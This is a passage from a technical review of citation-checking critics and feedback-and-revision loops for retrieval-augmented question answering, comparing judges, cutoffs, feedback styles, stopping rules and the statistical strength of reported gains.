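A stronger model also accounts for some of the gain. LQAC adapts ALCE's metrics by using GPT-4o and giving full marks to statements that need no citation. Its recall score closes about two thirds of the gap between ALCE's recall and CiteEval-Auto, without any reasoning about edits.

### Why a judge may reject good citations

A prompted language model can be far too strict. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer science papers that each cite one other paper. When GPT-4o saw the cited paper's abstract, it accepted only 17% of the correct citations, or 16% when the prompt included examples. With the full text, it accepted 36% without examples and 38% with them. Its precision was 1.0 in every case, meaning that its only errors were rejections of correct citations.

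The researchers attribute this to the judge's lack of specialist knowledge and its sensitivity to wording. One excerpt mentions the technique "Variational Information Maximization" and cites *The IM Algorithm: A variational approach to Information Maximization*. The judge replied that it could not tell whether the paper supports the claim. Missing text must also matter, since recall roughly doubled when the judge could read beyond the abstract.

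A critic in a loop normally has the passage that the generator used, so it should do better than this. But a 100-word passage can still depend on the text around it, for instance when it refers to its subject by an abbreviation that the article defined earlier.

Choi and colleagues responded with an agent, also called CiteGuard, that can fetch the text around a claim and search inside papers. With the model DeepSeek-R1, it was 68.1% accurate, close to people's 69.2%. However, that figure is for finding the paper that belongs in a gap, not for accepting or rejecting a given citation. The result suggests that more context helps, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the agent would raise as a critic.

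### Citation judges in 2026

On ordinary claims, newer judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge whether quotes support medical claims, and reports that it matched two annotators on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 quote-claim pairs. The annotators matched each other on 91.4%. The labels included partial support, which ChatGPT had judged poorly in 2023. Short quotes are easy to judge, though, because the judge doesn't have to search a long passage.

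Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three models check claims against transcripts of the YouTube videos they cited. The models agreed with the first annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the second on 80% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that the first annotator had marked as unsupported. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, mostly because it more readily called claims overstated.

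Subtle errors are much harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations and either replaced the case or changed only the page number within the same case. The judge saw the text of the cited page. These are some of the results on court opinions:

| Judge | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
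| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Every judge caught almost all citations to the wrong case, which resemble the randomly shuffled citations that IFL's critic trained on. The judges often accepted wrong pages because these usually have the right topic. GPT-5.4 caught no more wrong pages than the much older GPT-4o, but it raised far fewer false alarms. When the prompt told the models to verify support on the cited page, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. Some of the misses may not be real errors, since legal experts agreed with Verma's labels for court opinions only 88% of the time.

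In another test, false alarms were the main problem. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a long report. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, when the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Eight judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of error, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported.

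The two results are compatible because the tests used different kinds of errors. Many of the altered claims in the long report contradict the source, while a wrong page lacks the key fact. The lighthouse museum error is the second kind, so I expect current judges to miss it fairly often.

More expensive models are not reliably better critics. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for factual support and cost 49 times as much as the cheapest judge, but the differences among the eight judges were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini was best at judging whether a source is relevant, and it cost less than a twentieth as much as Opus. These results come from a single synthetic report, and the newest models may do better.

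Judges are also less reliable at classifying a fault than at detecting one. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that gives each claim in a legal answer one of four verdicts. Its exact verdict matched the human one only 45.8% of the time (kappa of 0.275), although the tool and the human reviewers often agreed that the support was inadequate. This is a problem for written feedback, because the type of fault determines whether the generator should replace the citation or change the claim. The same project's judge of overall correctness agreed much more closely with human ratings (kappa of 0.85).

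Adding another judge may not solve these problems. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 statements. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). If judges make the same mistakes, a vote between them won't remove those mistakes.

### How strict the critic should be

Much of the difference between critics is in how strict they are. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five critics on 208 human-labeled scientific claims.

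| Critic | False alarms (share of good citations flagged) | Misses (share of bad citations accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 75% | 3% |

AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and the DeBERTa model also output a continuous score, and their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90. They rank citations about equally well but use different cutoffs for separating good citations from bad ones. When the researchers applied all five critics to the same new answers, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the critic. One critic accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that another flagged.

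A developer can therefore move the line instead of looking for a better model. Goo and colleagues describe a way to do this, called split conformal prediction. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported, have the critic score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, flag everything that scores no higher than the score in position k:

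k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation is similar to the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among them, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the line.

The guarantee depends heavily on that similarity. The researchers chose a cutoff to meet a 90% target on easy examples, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. With that cutoff, the critic caught only 37% of harder errors that people had labelled. Recalibrating on harder examples restored the guarantee, but the critic then flagged more citations overall.

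How strict a critic should be also depends on how many errors the draft contains. The next table applies Verma's rates for wrong pages to a hypothetical set of 100 citations.

| Critic | Bad citations in the draft | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 30 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 66% |
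| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 11 | 19 | 3 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 50% |

If 10 citations were bad, GPT-5.4 would flag twice as many good citations as bad ones, even though its accuracy had not changed. A generator that acted on every comment could easily do more harm than good. With Opus as the critic, it would leave more errors in place but damage fewer good citations.

If the loop works, the same thing happens from one round to the next, since each revision leaves fewer errors to find. The critic's accuracy may drop as well. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models as critics on nine tasks and found good answers harder to critique than bad ones. A cutoff that suits the first draft may therefore be too strict for the third.

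## From scores to feedback to a revised answer

A score alone doesn't identify what the generator should change, so every loop needs a way to turn scores into instructions. IFL uses one general message for each aspect. Other systems describe a particular error or edit the citations directly.

### One message for each aspect

IFL's loop has four steps:

1. ChatGPT answers the question from the retrieved documents, using a prompt with instructions and a worked example.
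2. The critic scores the answer for fluency, correctness and citations. Scores outside the range from −2 to 2 become −2 or 2.
3. The program compares each score with the critic's average scores for good and bad answers, and chooses praise or advice.
4. ChatGPT receives these messages with an instruction to "continually refine the previous answer for higher quality", and writes a new version.

The new version then goes back to the critic. Lee and colleagues tested one and two rounds. They give this example of the third step:

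| Aspect | Average bad score | Average good score | Score in the example | Message to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −1.36 | −0.35 | −0.93 | Try to be more concise and less repetitive |
| Correctness | −1.25 | 1.12 | 1.25 | You did great |
| Citations | −1.75 | 0.93 | 0.51 | You cited appropriate results, but give the result number for each citation |

The correctness score is above the average for good answers, so its message contains only praise. The citation score is 84% of the way from the bad average to the good one, and its message mixes praise with advice. The fluency score is only 43% of the way up, and its message contains just advice. Lee and colleagues don't state the cutoffs, but the example fits a rule in which the message depends on which average is closer.

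If only scores above the average for good answers earn praise without advice, roughly half of all good answers would get some advice on any given aspect. IFL also has no rule for leaving a good draft alone, so even an answer praised on all three aspects goes back to ChatGPT with the instruction to refine it.

The messages are also very general. The citation message doesn't say which sentence has a problem, or whether its citation is missing or wrong.

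The loop changes only ChatGPT's prompt, not its weights, despite the word "learning" in the loop's name. Lee and colleagues train only the critic, and they do so before the loop starts. Feedback doesn't carry over to the next question, so if ChatGPT omits a citation and adds it after a message from the critic, it is just as likely to omit one next time.

The loop works even with models that developers can use only through an API, but it requires extra calls for every new question.

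### A2R puts the thresholds in a prompt

A2R replaces the trained critic with ALCE's metrics and has the generator write the feedback. Let x be the question, e the retrieved passages and M a call to the generator, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The algorithm is:

- **First draft:** Y₀ = M(answer prompt, x, e)
- **Scores:** Sₜ = metrics(Yₜ, reference answer)
- **Feedback:** Fₜ = M(feedback prompt, Sₜ, x, e, Yₜ)
- **Revision:** Yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, e, Yₜ, Fₜ)
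- **Final answer:** Ŷ = M(revision prompt, x, e, Y₀, F₀, …, Yₜ, Fₜ)

For ASQA and ELI5, the scores are correctness, citation recall and citation precision. The feedback prompt contains a threshold for each. If citation recall is below its threshold, the model should ask for a credible source for every factual statement. If it is above, the model should say that performance is satisfactory. Lee and colleagues print the prompt with placeholders and don't give the threshold values.

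In one example, the question is who voices Darth Vader. The first draft names James Earl Jones in its opening sentence but doesn't cite a source there. It scores 50 for correctness, 55 for citation recall and 83 for citation precision. The feedback is that correctness and precision are good but the citations need to be better. The revision adds a citation to the opening sentence and cuts some filler, and the scores rise to 66, 75 and 100.

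The citation recall scores match the share of sentences that have a citation, which is five of nine in the draft and six of eight in the revision. Adding the missing citation alone would have raised recall to 67, and the rest of the gain comes from dropping an uncited sentence.

The loop stops after a maximum number of rounds or when a stopping condition is met. The threshold for this condition comes from averaging the scores for the different aspects, according to a footnote that gives no value. If the program simply averages a draft's three scores, good citations can offset a wrong answer. A draft with 0 for correctness and 100 for both citation metrics would average 67, slightly more than the first Darth Vader draft.

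The published algorithm checks the stopping condition after the revision, so even a perfect first draft gets revised once. Self-Refine (Madaan et al.) checks before revising, so the model can leave a good draft unchanged.

A2R's generator writes a new final answer after reading all the earlier drafts and feedback, which should help it avoid repeating mistakes. But the loop returns this answer without scoring it, so a new error could get through.

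### When the feedback doesn't match the score

Lee and colleagues describe an ASQA answer that scored 0 for correctness, 57 for citation recall and 80 for citation precision. The feedback to the generator included "your answer is factually accurate", followed by "Great job!" They call this a feedback–metric mismatch and report that such errors lead to lower scores in later rounds.

One likely cause is that a language model has to compare the score with the threshold while also reading the question, passages and draft. Ordinary code could make the comparison reliably and leave only the wording to the model.

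Another possible factor is that the model receives the score and the passages but not the reference answer. A draft can repeat the passages accurately and still contain none of the expected short answers, so it looks right but scores 0.

A QAMPARI example has a stranger mismatch. The question asks which film the company Syncopy produced with Christopher Nolan as screenwriter, and the draft answers *Memento*, with a citation. All its scores are 0. The feedback discusses S. A. Rajkumar composing music for a film, which is unrelated to the question, and wrongly says the draft has no citations. The generator still changes its answer to *The Prestige*, and the answer's precision rises from 0 to 100.

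It is hard to credit the feedback for that. The generator ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its output varies between attempts, and asking again without feedback might have produced the same answer.

In a third example, about why testicles contract during a cough, the feedback is to add citations for all factual statements, but the revision has two citations, down from three in the draft. Citation recall still rises from 10 to 12, and citation precision from 33 to 50. The generator deleted a two-sentence summary, so the recall scores are consistent with one supported sentence out of ten in the draft and one out of eight in the revision.

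Correctness rises from 33 to 66 in the same revision, although only the citations changed in the remaining text. The entailment model seems to have classified one of the three sub-claims differently for no good reason. A rising score in a single example is therefore weak evidence that the generator followed the feedback.

### Critiques of specific errors

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, give the generator much more detailed feedback. Their method, Detect, Critique, Refine (DCR), divides the work as follows:

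- **Detect:** MiniCheck compares each sentence with the source document. If it finds no errors, the text stays as it is.
- **Critique:** For each flagged sentence, a language model identifies the wrong words, explains the problem and suggests a correction.
- **Refine:** A language model reads all the critiques together and edits the text, changing as little as possible.

They tested DCR on summaries of documents, so the results may not carry over fully to cited answers.

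Edits improved factual consistency more when the critic also explained the error and suggested a correction than when it only identified the wrong words. The researchers trained a separate version of the critic for each kind of feedback. Llama 3 8B then made the edits, and GPT-4 rated factual consistency from 1 to 5. On summaries of interviews, the average rating rose by 0.39 with the full critique and by 0.19 with only the wrong words identified. On a second set of summaries, the gains were 0.19 and 0.04.

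Whether a separate detector helps depends on the critic. Without MiniCheck, a fine-tuned Llama 3 critic almost always reported no error, and it found the same error as human annotators in only 1% of cases. With MiniCheck, this rose to 58%. GPT-4 did better without MiniCheck, finding the same error as annotators in 76% of cases, compared with 61% when MiniCheck came first. Alone, GPT-4 critiqued every sentence, while in DCR it could not critique errors that MiniCheck had missed.

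MiniCheck also raises false alarms. According to human labels, only 54% of the sentences it flagged in the interview summaries were wrong. The critic then receives a prompt to explain the error, worded as if there must be one. When Wadhwa and colleagues read 50 critiques from each model, GPT-4 had recommended no change in 20% of them, but the fine-tuned Llama critics had done so in only 2% and 4%, so the smaller critics probably reported some faults that didn't exist.

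A bad critique is likely to lead to a bad edit, because the editing models usually follow the suggestions in the critique. GPT-4 carried out 92% of the suggestions, the fine-tuned Llama 3 editor 96%, and the Llama 2 editor only 69%.

### Edits that a program can carry out

If only the citations are at fault, the sentence doesn't need to be rewritten. Xu and colleagues tested a loop that changes an answer's citations but not its text. CiteEval-Auto lists citations to delete or add. After these edits are applied, the metric rates the new citations and suggests more edits.

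Editing improved the ratings for every model tested. Answers from larger models such as GPT-4o reached their best rating sooner, but smaller models in the same family eventually reached a similar level. However, CiteEval-Auto was used both to suggest the edits and to rate the results, so the experiment shows only that the citations scored higher on that metric. Human ratings would be needed to show that the citations had improved.

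*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that combines both approaches to write fact-checking articles. A language model first rewrites the draft so that the sources support each sentence. A program then deletes citations to web addresses outside the collected articles. For each factual sentence without a citation, it searches for similar passages and adds a citation only if an entailment model rates one of them as very likely to support the sentence.

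*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also allows the program to remove claims. The system checks answers about scanned documents, where each citation is a page number. If the cited page supports the claim, the citation stays. If it doesn't, the system searches up to two pages in either direction and moves the citation to a page that supports the claim. If it finds none, it removes the claim. When the page's image and its extracted text clearly contradict each other, the system keeps the claim and flags it, to avoid deleting claims because of uncertainty.

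The researchers tested this on a set with many deliberate errors, in which only 34.3% of the citations were correct.

| Method | What it can change | Citation precision afterwards | Correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite, with three different models | Citations and whole claims | 87.0% to 89.9% | 91.8% to 92.5% |
| CiteFix | Citations | 50.3% | 100% |
| RARR | Text | 36.8% | 94.0% |

CiteFix could move a citation but not remove an invented claim. RARR, which normally searches for evidence and rewrites unsupported text, rarely made a change when a citation pointed to the wrong page. Qian and colleagues had to rebuild CiteFix and adapt RARR for this task, so the original versions might do better in other settings.

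The last column matters because a program could raise precision by deleting most of the answer. Moving citations is also less reliable than the precision figures suggest. On errors that language models made naturally, the new page was the right one only 51% to 59% of the time.

### The Seoul example with each kind of feedback

In the example from the IFL paper, the answer correctly says that Seoul has 9.41 million people but cites document 2, which is about Daejeon, instead of document 1, which has the figure for Seoul. Lee and colleagues don't run this answer through their loop, so the feedback below is an illustration.

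| Kind of feedback | Feedback | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One message per aspect | Correctness is good. Make sure that each statement cites an appropriate search result. | The generator may cite document 1, cite both documents or change nothing |
| Critique of a specific error | Document 2 gives the population of Daejeon. Cite document 1 for Seoul. | The generator cites document 1 |
| Executable edits | Delete citation 2 because it is misleading. Add citation 1 because it has the missing evidence. | The program cites document 1 and leaves the text alone |

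The general message may be enough here, because the answer has one sentence and there is only one other document to cite. In an answer with ten sentences, the generator would have to work out which citation was wrong. If it cited both documents instead of choosing one, citation recall would be 100% but precision only 50%.

A misleading score could make things worse. If IFL's critic gave this answer 0.51 for citations, as in the earlier example, the feedback would be that the citations are appropriate but should include result numbers, which are already there.

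As published, DCR would miss this error because it compares each sentence with the whole source. Given both documents, MiniCheck would find the figure for Seoul in document 1 and accept the sentence. The detector should therefore be given only the cited document. The critic should be given both, because with only the Daejeon document it might suggest changing 9.41 million to 1.44 million, and the revised sentence would give the wrong figure for Seoul.

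Executable edits are the safest choice for this error, but they don't work for the other Seoul example, where the answer cites the correct document but gives the wrong population, 2 million. CiteEval's loop can only change the citation, so the false number would remain. AtomCite's policy would remove the claim and leave the question unanswered. A good critique would supply the right number.

A loop that corrects both citations and text has to decide which is at fault, and judges often get this wrong. A wrong decision matters less if the program can undo an edit that lowers the score.

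### What a round costs

The base model needs one call per question. The table shows what each loop adds, assuming that IFL uses fixed messages, which Lee and colleagues don't make entirely clear.

| Loop | Language model calls per round | Separate scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| IFL | 1 for the revision | The critic scores three aspects |
| Self-Refine | 1 for feedback and 1 for the revision | None |
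| A2R | 1 for feedback and 1 for the revision, plus 1 at the end | An entailment model checks the citations |
| DCR | 1 for each flagged sentence and 1 for the revision | MiniCheck reads every sentence |
| CiteEval's loop | 1 to classify the statements and 1 to edit and rate the citations | None |

Two rounds of feedback and revision take three generator calls with IFL, five with Self-Refine and six with A2R, including the first draft. A2R's calls also get longer because each feedback and revision prompt repeats the question and passages, and the final prompt includes every draft. Lee and colleagues tested only about 100 questions from each dataset because of the cost.

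Scoring adds to this. The three-sentence lighthouse answer takes three runs of the entailment model for citation recall and four more for citation precision. Each run takes much less computation than a call to a large generator, and a program can do many of them at once. But the user still has to wait, because the revision can't begin until the feedback is ready.

DCR and CiteEval's loop can need fewer calls on good drafts. If MiniCheck flags nothing, DCR needs no further calls. CiteEval's loop can probably reuse its classification of the statements, since the text doesn't change, and then needs only one call in each later round.

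A system can also do all its checking in a single pass. *VeriCite* (2025) prompts the model for a first answer, then for an answer from each passage separately, and finally for a version that merges the statements and their citations. Five passages require at least seven calls, about the same as two rounds of A2R. But the number of calls is known in advance, and the calls for separate passages can run in parallel.

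### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of rounds. Most of the gain usually comes early. In Self-Refine's tests on making code more efficient, the average score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two. Later rounds helped more on a task of writing sentences with many required words, where the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then to 46.7 and 49.7.

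Extra rounds can also improve one aspect of an answer while making another worse. *GIER* (2025) ran five rounds of self-refinement on several tasks and found that most gains came in the first three. When the model had to select sentences from privacy policies, recall rose in every round while precision steadily fell. The same could happen to citations if the model keeps adding sources in response to feedback.

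Forced revisions are especially risky when the draft is already right. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested small language models on programming problems and counted how many answers each round fixed and how many it broke. Without early stopping, almost every round broke more than it fixed. One pair of models lost a net 6 problems in the first round, 7 in the second and 22 in the third. Stopping as soon as the code passed its tests kept the successful fixes and prevented revisions from breaking working code.

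A score threshold avoids these unnecessary rounds. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out where to set it. Let x be the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let β be the value of a full point and c the cost of a round. Under their assumptions, it is worth continuing as long as

β × (expected increase in x) > c

When a full point is worth 20 cents and a round costs 1 cent, another round is worthwhile only if we expect it to raise the score by more than 0.05 points.

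They prove that the best policy is then a single threshold that stays the same from round to round. The proof requires that the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, and that the program keeps the best version so far, so the score can never fall.

The researchers measured three models over ten rounds of code improvement. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily. They then compared stopping rules on 50 new problems. In every setting they tried, the threshold rule did better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

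Cited answers may not fit these assumptions so well. In the model used by Hammar and colleagues, a low score always means there is a lot to gain. But a draft can have a low score because the passages don't contain the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about where administrators of the UN Development Programme went to school, which none of the retrieved passages mention. A2R uses the same passages in every round, so better feedback cannot help. A loop with only a threshold would keep revising such a draft until it reached the maximum number of rounds.

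A threshold can also stop the loop too early. *TASR* (2026) studies systems that retrieve more passages in each round. Its rule stops retrieval when the model gives the same short answer twice in a row, with an estimated probability above 25% that the answer is correct. In one example, the first answer was wrong but passed the 25% threshold. Retrieval continued because there was no earlier answer to match, and a new passage led the model to the correct film, *The Tempest*. For a longer cited answer, an equivalent rule would stop when a revision no longer changes the claims or citations.

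Keeping the best version so far works with either a fixed number of rounds or a threshold. It would protect against a bad last revision, unlike Self-Refine, which returns the latest version. IFL could also benefit, because its second round lost most of the fluency gain from the first. The only extra step is scoring the last version before returning it.

When answers are scored on several aspects, the program needs a rule for deciding which answer is best. If it averages the scores, a large gain in citation precision can make up for a lost fact. A stricter rule would accept a revision only if no aspect's score falls by more than a small margin.

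The larger problem is that citation critics are much less reliable than tests for code. A program that picks the highest-scoring of several drafts tends to favour drafts that the critic has overrated. More rounds give it more chances to make this mistake, so I would allow at most two or three, even with a good threshold.

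## What the loops gain over their base models

IFL and A2R both improved ChatGPT's citation scores but did little for its correctness. Neither team tested enough alternatives to show how much of the improvement came from the critic. Both teams used 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so their results are useful as evidence about the method but not as a guide to how well models cite today.

### IFL on ASQA

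Lee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's first answers to ASQA questions with its answers after one and two rounds of IFL.

| | MAUVE | EM recall | Citation recall | Citation precision | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.51 | 22.07 | 56.26 | 63.51 | 74 |
| One round | 85.96 | 21.25 | 62.22 | 67.26 | 63 |
| Two rounds | 78.24 | 23.09 | 60.77 | 67.60 | 63 |

The citation gains came in the first round. Citation F1 comes to 59.7 for the base model, 64.6 after one round and 64.0 after two, so the second round used another call to ChatGPT without improving the citations overall. EM recall fell by 0.8 points after the first round but was 1.0 point above the base model after the second.

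The largest gain was in fluency, measured by MAUVE, which rose by 8.45 points in the first round. Only 0.73 points of that gain remained after the second round. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of about 8%, which is true only of the first round.

A swing of 8 points in MAUVE in one run is weak evidence of better writing, because the metric may be unstable. When Gao and colleagues picked the best-cited of four ChatGPT answers to each ASQA question, MAUVE rose from 66.6 to 77.0, although they weren't selecting for fluency. The same procedure lowered it slightly on ELI5. Length may also have contributed to the first-round gain, since MAUVE is sensitive to it and cutting ChatGPT's answers from 74 words to 63 brought them closer to ASQA's human answers, which average about 65. This explanation is less simple, because the answers were just as short after the second round, when the gain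 had gone, so something else, such as a change of style, would have to have cancelled the benefit.

Shorter answers could explain more of the gain in citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences with full support, so deleting an unsupported sentence raises it even if nothing else changes. If ChatGPT had deleted a share x of its sentences, all of them unsupported, and repaired no citations, the first-round score would need

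56.26 / (1 − x) = 62.22

which gives x = 0.096. Deleting just under 10% of the sentences would have been enough, and ChatGPT actually cut 15% of its words. Lee and colleagues don't report how many citations ChatGPT repaired and how many sentences it dropped. Dropping unsupported sentences isn't a bad result, though. EM recall barely changed, so readers got about as many of the expected answers in less text.

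The most important missing control is revision without a critic. Most of IFL's messages are requests for conciseness and clear citations, so a fixed instruction to shorten the answer and cite every sentence might have worked as well. Lee and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so random variation in ChatGPT's output could account for some of the differences. They tested only ASQA, which also supplied the questions for the critic's training data.

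The trained critic guided the revisions, but a separate entailment model measured the results, which makes the citation gains more credible. ChatGPT could not raise its scores just by exploiting a quirk of the critic, unless the entailment model had the same quirk.

### A2R on three datasets

The A2R experiments include a version of the control that IFL lacks. Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its answers to about 100 questions from each ALCE dataset in two ways. In one, it received feedback based on the metric scores. In the other, which they call intrinsic, it judged its own answers without scores, as in Self-Refine.

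| Dataset and method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASQA** (EM recall) | | | | |
| Base model | 19.7 | 43.2 | 61.1 | 78.1 |
| Own judgment, one round | 20.2 | 31.5 | 51.9 | 72.9 |
| Own judgment, two rounds | 20.4 | 34.5 | 48.9 | 76.4 |
| Metric feedback, one round | 21.9 | 48.7 | 63.1 | 76.7 |
| Metric feedback, two rounds | 20.8 | 52.0 | 65.2 | 77.7 |
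| **ELI5** (claim recall) | | | | |
| Base model | 25.3 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 42.5 |
| Own judgment, one round | 23.7 | 8.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| Own judgment, two rounds | 24.3 | 8.0 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Metric feedback, one round | 25.3 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 65.9 |
| Metric feedback, two rounds | 25.6 | 11.7 | 32.3 | 67.7 |
| **QAMPARI** (recall-5 / precision) | | | | |
| Base model | 18.6 / 23.5 | 17.7 | 19.0 | – |
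| Own judgment, one round | 6.4 / 2.4 | 10.5 | 21.1 | – |
| Own judgment, two rounds | 4.8 / 1.9 | 9.2 | 20.3 | – |
| Metric feedback, one round | 18.6 / 24.4 | 19.8 | 21.4 | – |
| Metric feedback, two rounds | 18.8 / 24.6 | 20.1 | 22.2 | – |

With metric feedback, both citation scores rose in both rounds on all three datasets. When ChatGPT relied on its own judgment, citation recall fell on all three. The contrast is clearest on ASQA, where recall rose from 43.2 to 52.0 with metric feedback and fell to 34.5 without it.

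Correctness changed little. On ELI5, the gain of 0.3 points amounts to roughly one more sub-claim out of about 300 across 100 questions. On QAMPARI, the gain of 0.2 points in recall-5 amounts to one more correct item in one list. On ASQA, EM recall rose by 2.2 points in the first round and fell by half that amount in the second.

These small gains are more disappointing because ChatGPT had help from correctness scores based on the reference answers, which a real deployment wouldn't have. However, the scores don't include the right answer, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages often don't contain it either.

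The citation scores need no reference answers, so the citation gains are the result most likely to carry over to real use. However, ChatGPT received correctness and citation feedback together, and the experiment did not test citation feedback alone. A2R also used the same entailment model to guide the revisions and measure the results, so it lacks the separation between feedback and evaluation that made IFL's citation gains more credible.

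The own-judgment arm is not an entirely fair control. Its precision on QAMPARI fell from 23.5 to 2.4 in one round, too steep a drop for a few bad edits to explain. QAMPARI requires a list whose items match the reference answers exactly, so a likely cause is that ChatGPT turned its lists into sentences or added commentary. A clearer instruction about format might have prevented much of the drop.

Neither IFL nor A2R tests what happens when every draft gets the same advice. A2R's feedback on citation recall is usually some version of "cite a source for every factual statement". If that sentence alone raised citation recall to 52.0, the scores would be unnecessary.

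The ELI5 results also cast doubt on an explanation Lee and colleagues offer for the rise in MAUVE. They suggest that better correctness and citations may have made the answers more fluent, because ChatGPT was drawing on well-written passages. But MAUVE rose by 18.9 points after one round of revision guided by ChatGPT's own judgment, even though correctness and both citation scores fell. It rose by 23.4 points with metric feedback, so most of the increase came simply from rewriting the answer.

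### Revising without outside information

Lee and colleagues built A2R around metrics partly because of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Huang, Chen and colleagues. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), that paper's central finding is that a second attempt at a reasoning task without external feedback can preserve errors or introduce new ones. A model that knew enough to recognize its mistake might not have made it in the first place.

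Citations are somewhat different because the evidence is already in the prompt, so ChatGPT could check each sentence against the passages without new facts. It still made its citations worse, which suggests the problem was poor judgment as well as missing information.

In a small *VeriCite* experiment on 200 ASQA questions, Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and either Llama itself, an entailment model or DeepSeek-R1 decided whether the passages supported each statement. Correctness and citation quality were both noticeably lower when Llama checked its own statements than when the entailment model did. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger language model, was about as good as the entailment model on citations and slightly better on correctness. A language model can evidently check statements well if it is strong enough.

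Some recent systems can catch many of their own errors. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems on whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. Given the relevant papers, the systems described 38 as near matches for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. Acting on those checks would have reduced the share of wrong claims from 68% to 36%. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat ChatGPT's failure in 2023 as a permanent limit on self-checking.

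*Training-Free Interventions* also recommends counting corrections and regressions separately. The two loop papers report only averages, which don't show how often a revision makes an answer worse. On 100 questions, an average gain of 8.8 points could mean that a few answers improved a lot and the rest stayed the same, or that 40 improved and 25 got worse. The difference matters to a developer because rejecting bad revisions would help much more in the second case.

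### How much could be chance

The IFL and A2R results have no confidence intervals, but another experiment on the same questions gives a rough idea of how wide they might be. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) studied how shortening the retrieved passages before the model reads them affects citations. For one method, Mody measured citation precision against both the shortened text and the original passages. The average difference over 944 ASQA questions was 74.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.1 to 76.7, or about ±2.8 points.

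The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For n questions, the margin is roughly

2.8 × √(944 / n)

which gives ±8.6 points for 100 questions. IFL's margin depends on how many questions Lee and colleagues used, which they don't report. ALCE's public release has 948 for ASQA, slightly fewer than the 1,000 that Gao and colleagues describe, and the table assumes that IFL used all of them.

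| Comparison on ASQA | Difference in points | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| IFL, citation recall after one round | +6.0 | ±2.8 |
| IFL, citation precision after one round | +3.8 | ±2.8 |
| IFL, EM recall after two rounds | +1.0 | ±2.8 |
| A2R, citation recall after two rounds | +8.8 | ±8.6 |
| A2R, citation precision after two rounds | +4.1 | ±8.6 |
| A2R, metric feedback over own judgment, citation recall | +17.5 | ±8.6 |

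IFL's citation gains are probably too large to be sampling error, if the assumption about the number of questions is right. A2R's gain in citation recall is about equal to the margin of error, and its gain in precision is well below it. The advantage of metric feedback over ChatGPT's own judgment is about twice the margin, which makes it the most solid result in either paper.

These margins are only approximate. The true margins for the loops may be narrower, because Mody compared two scores that differ greatly, while a draft and its revision usually resemble each other. They could also be wider, because Mody's interval treats the model's answers as fixed and so leaves out the variation from running the generator again, and A2R's generator ran at a temperature of 0.7. Lee and colleagues report that two rounds gave the best results, so they may have chosen the number of rounds after seeing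 the scores.

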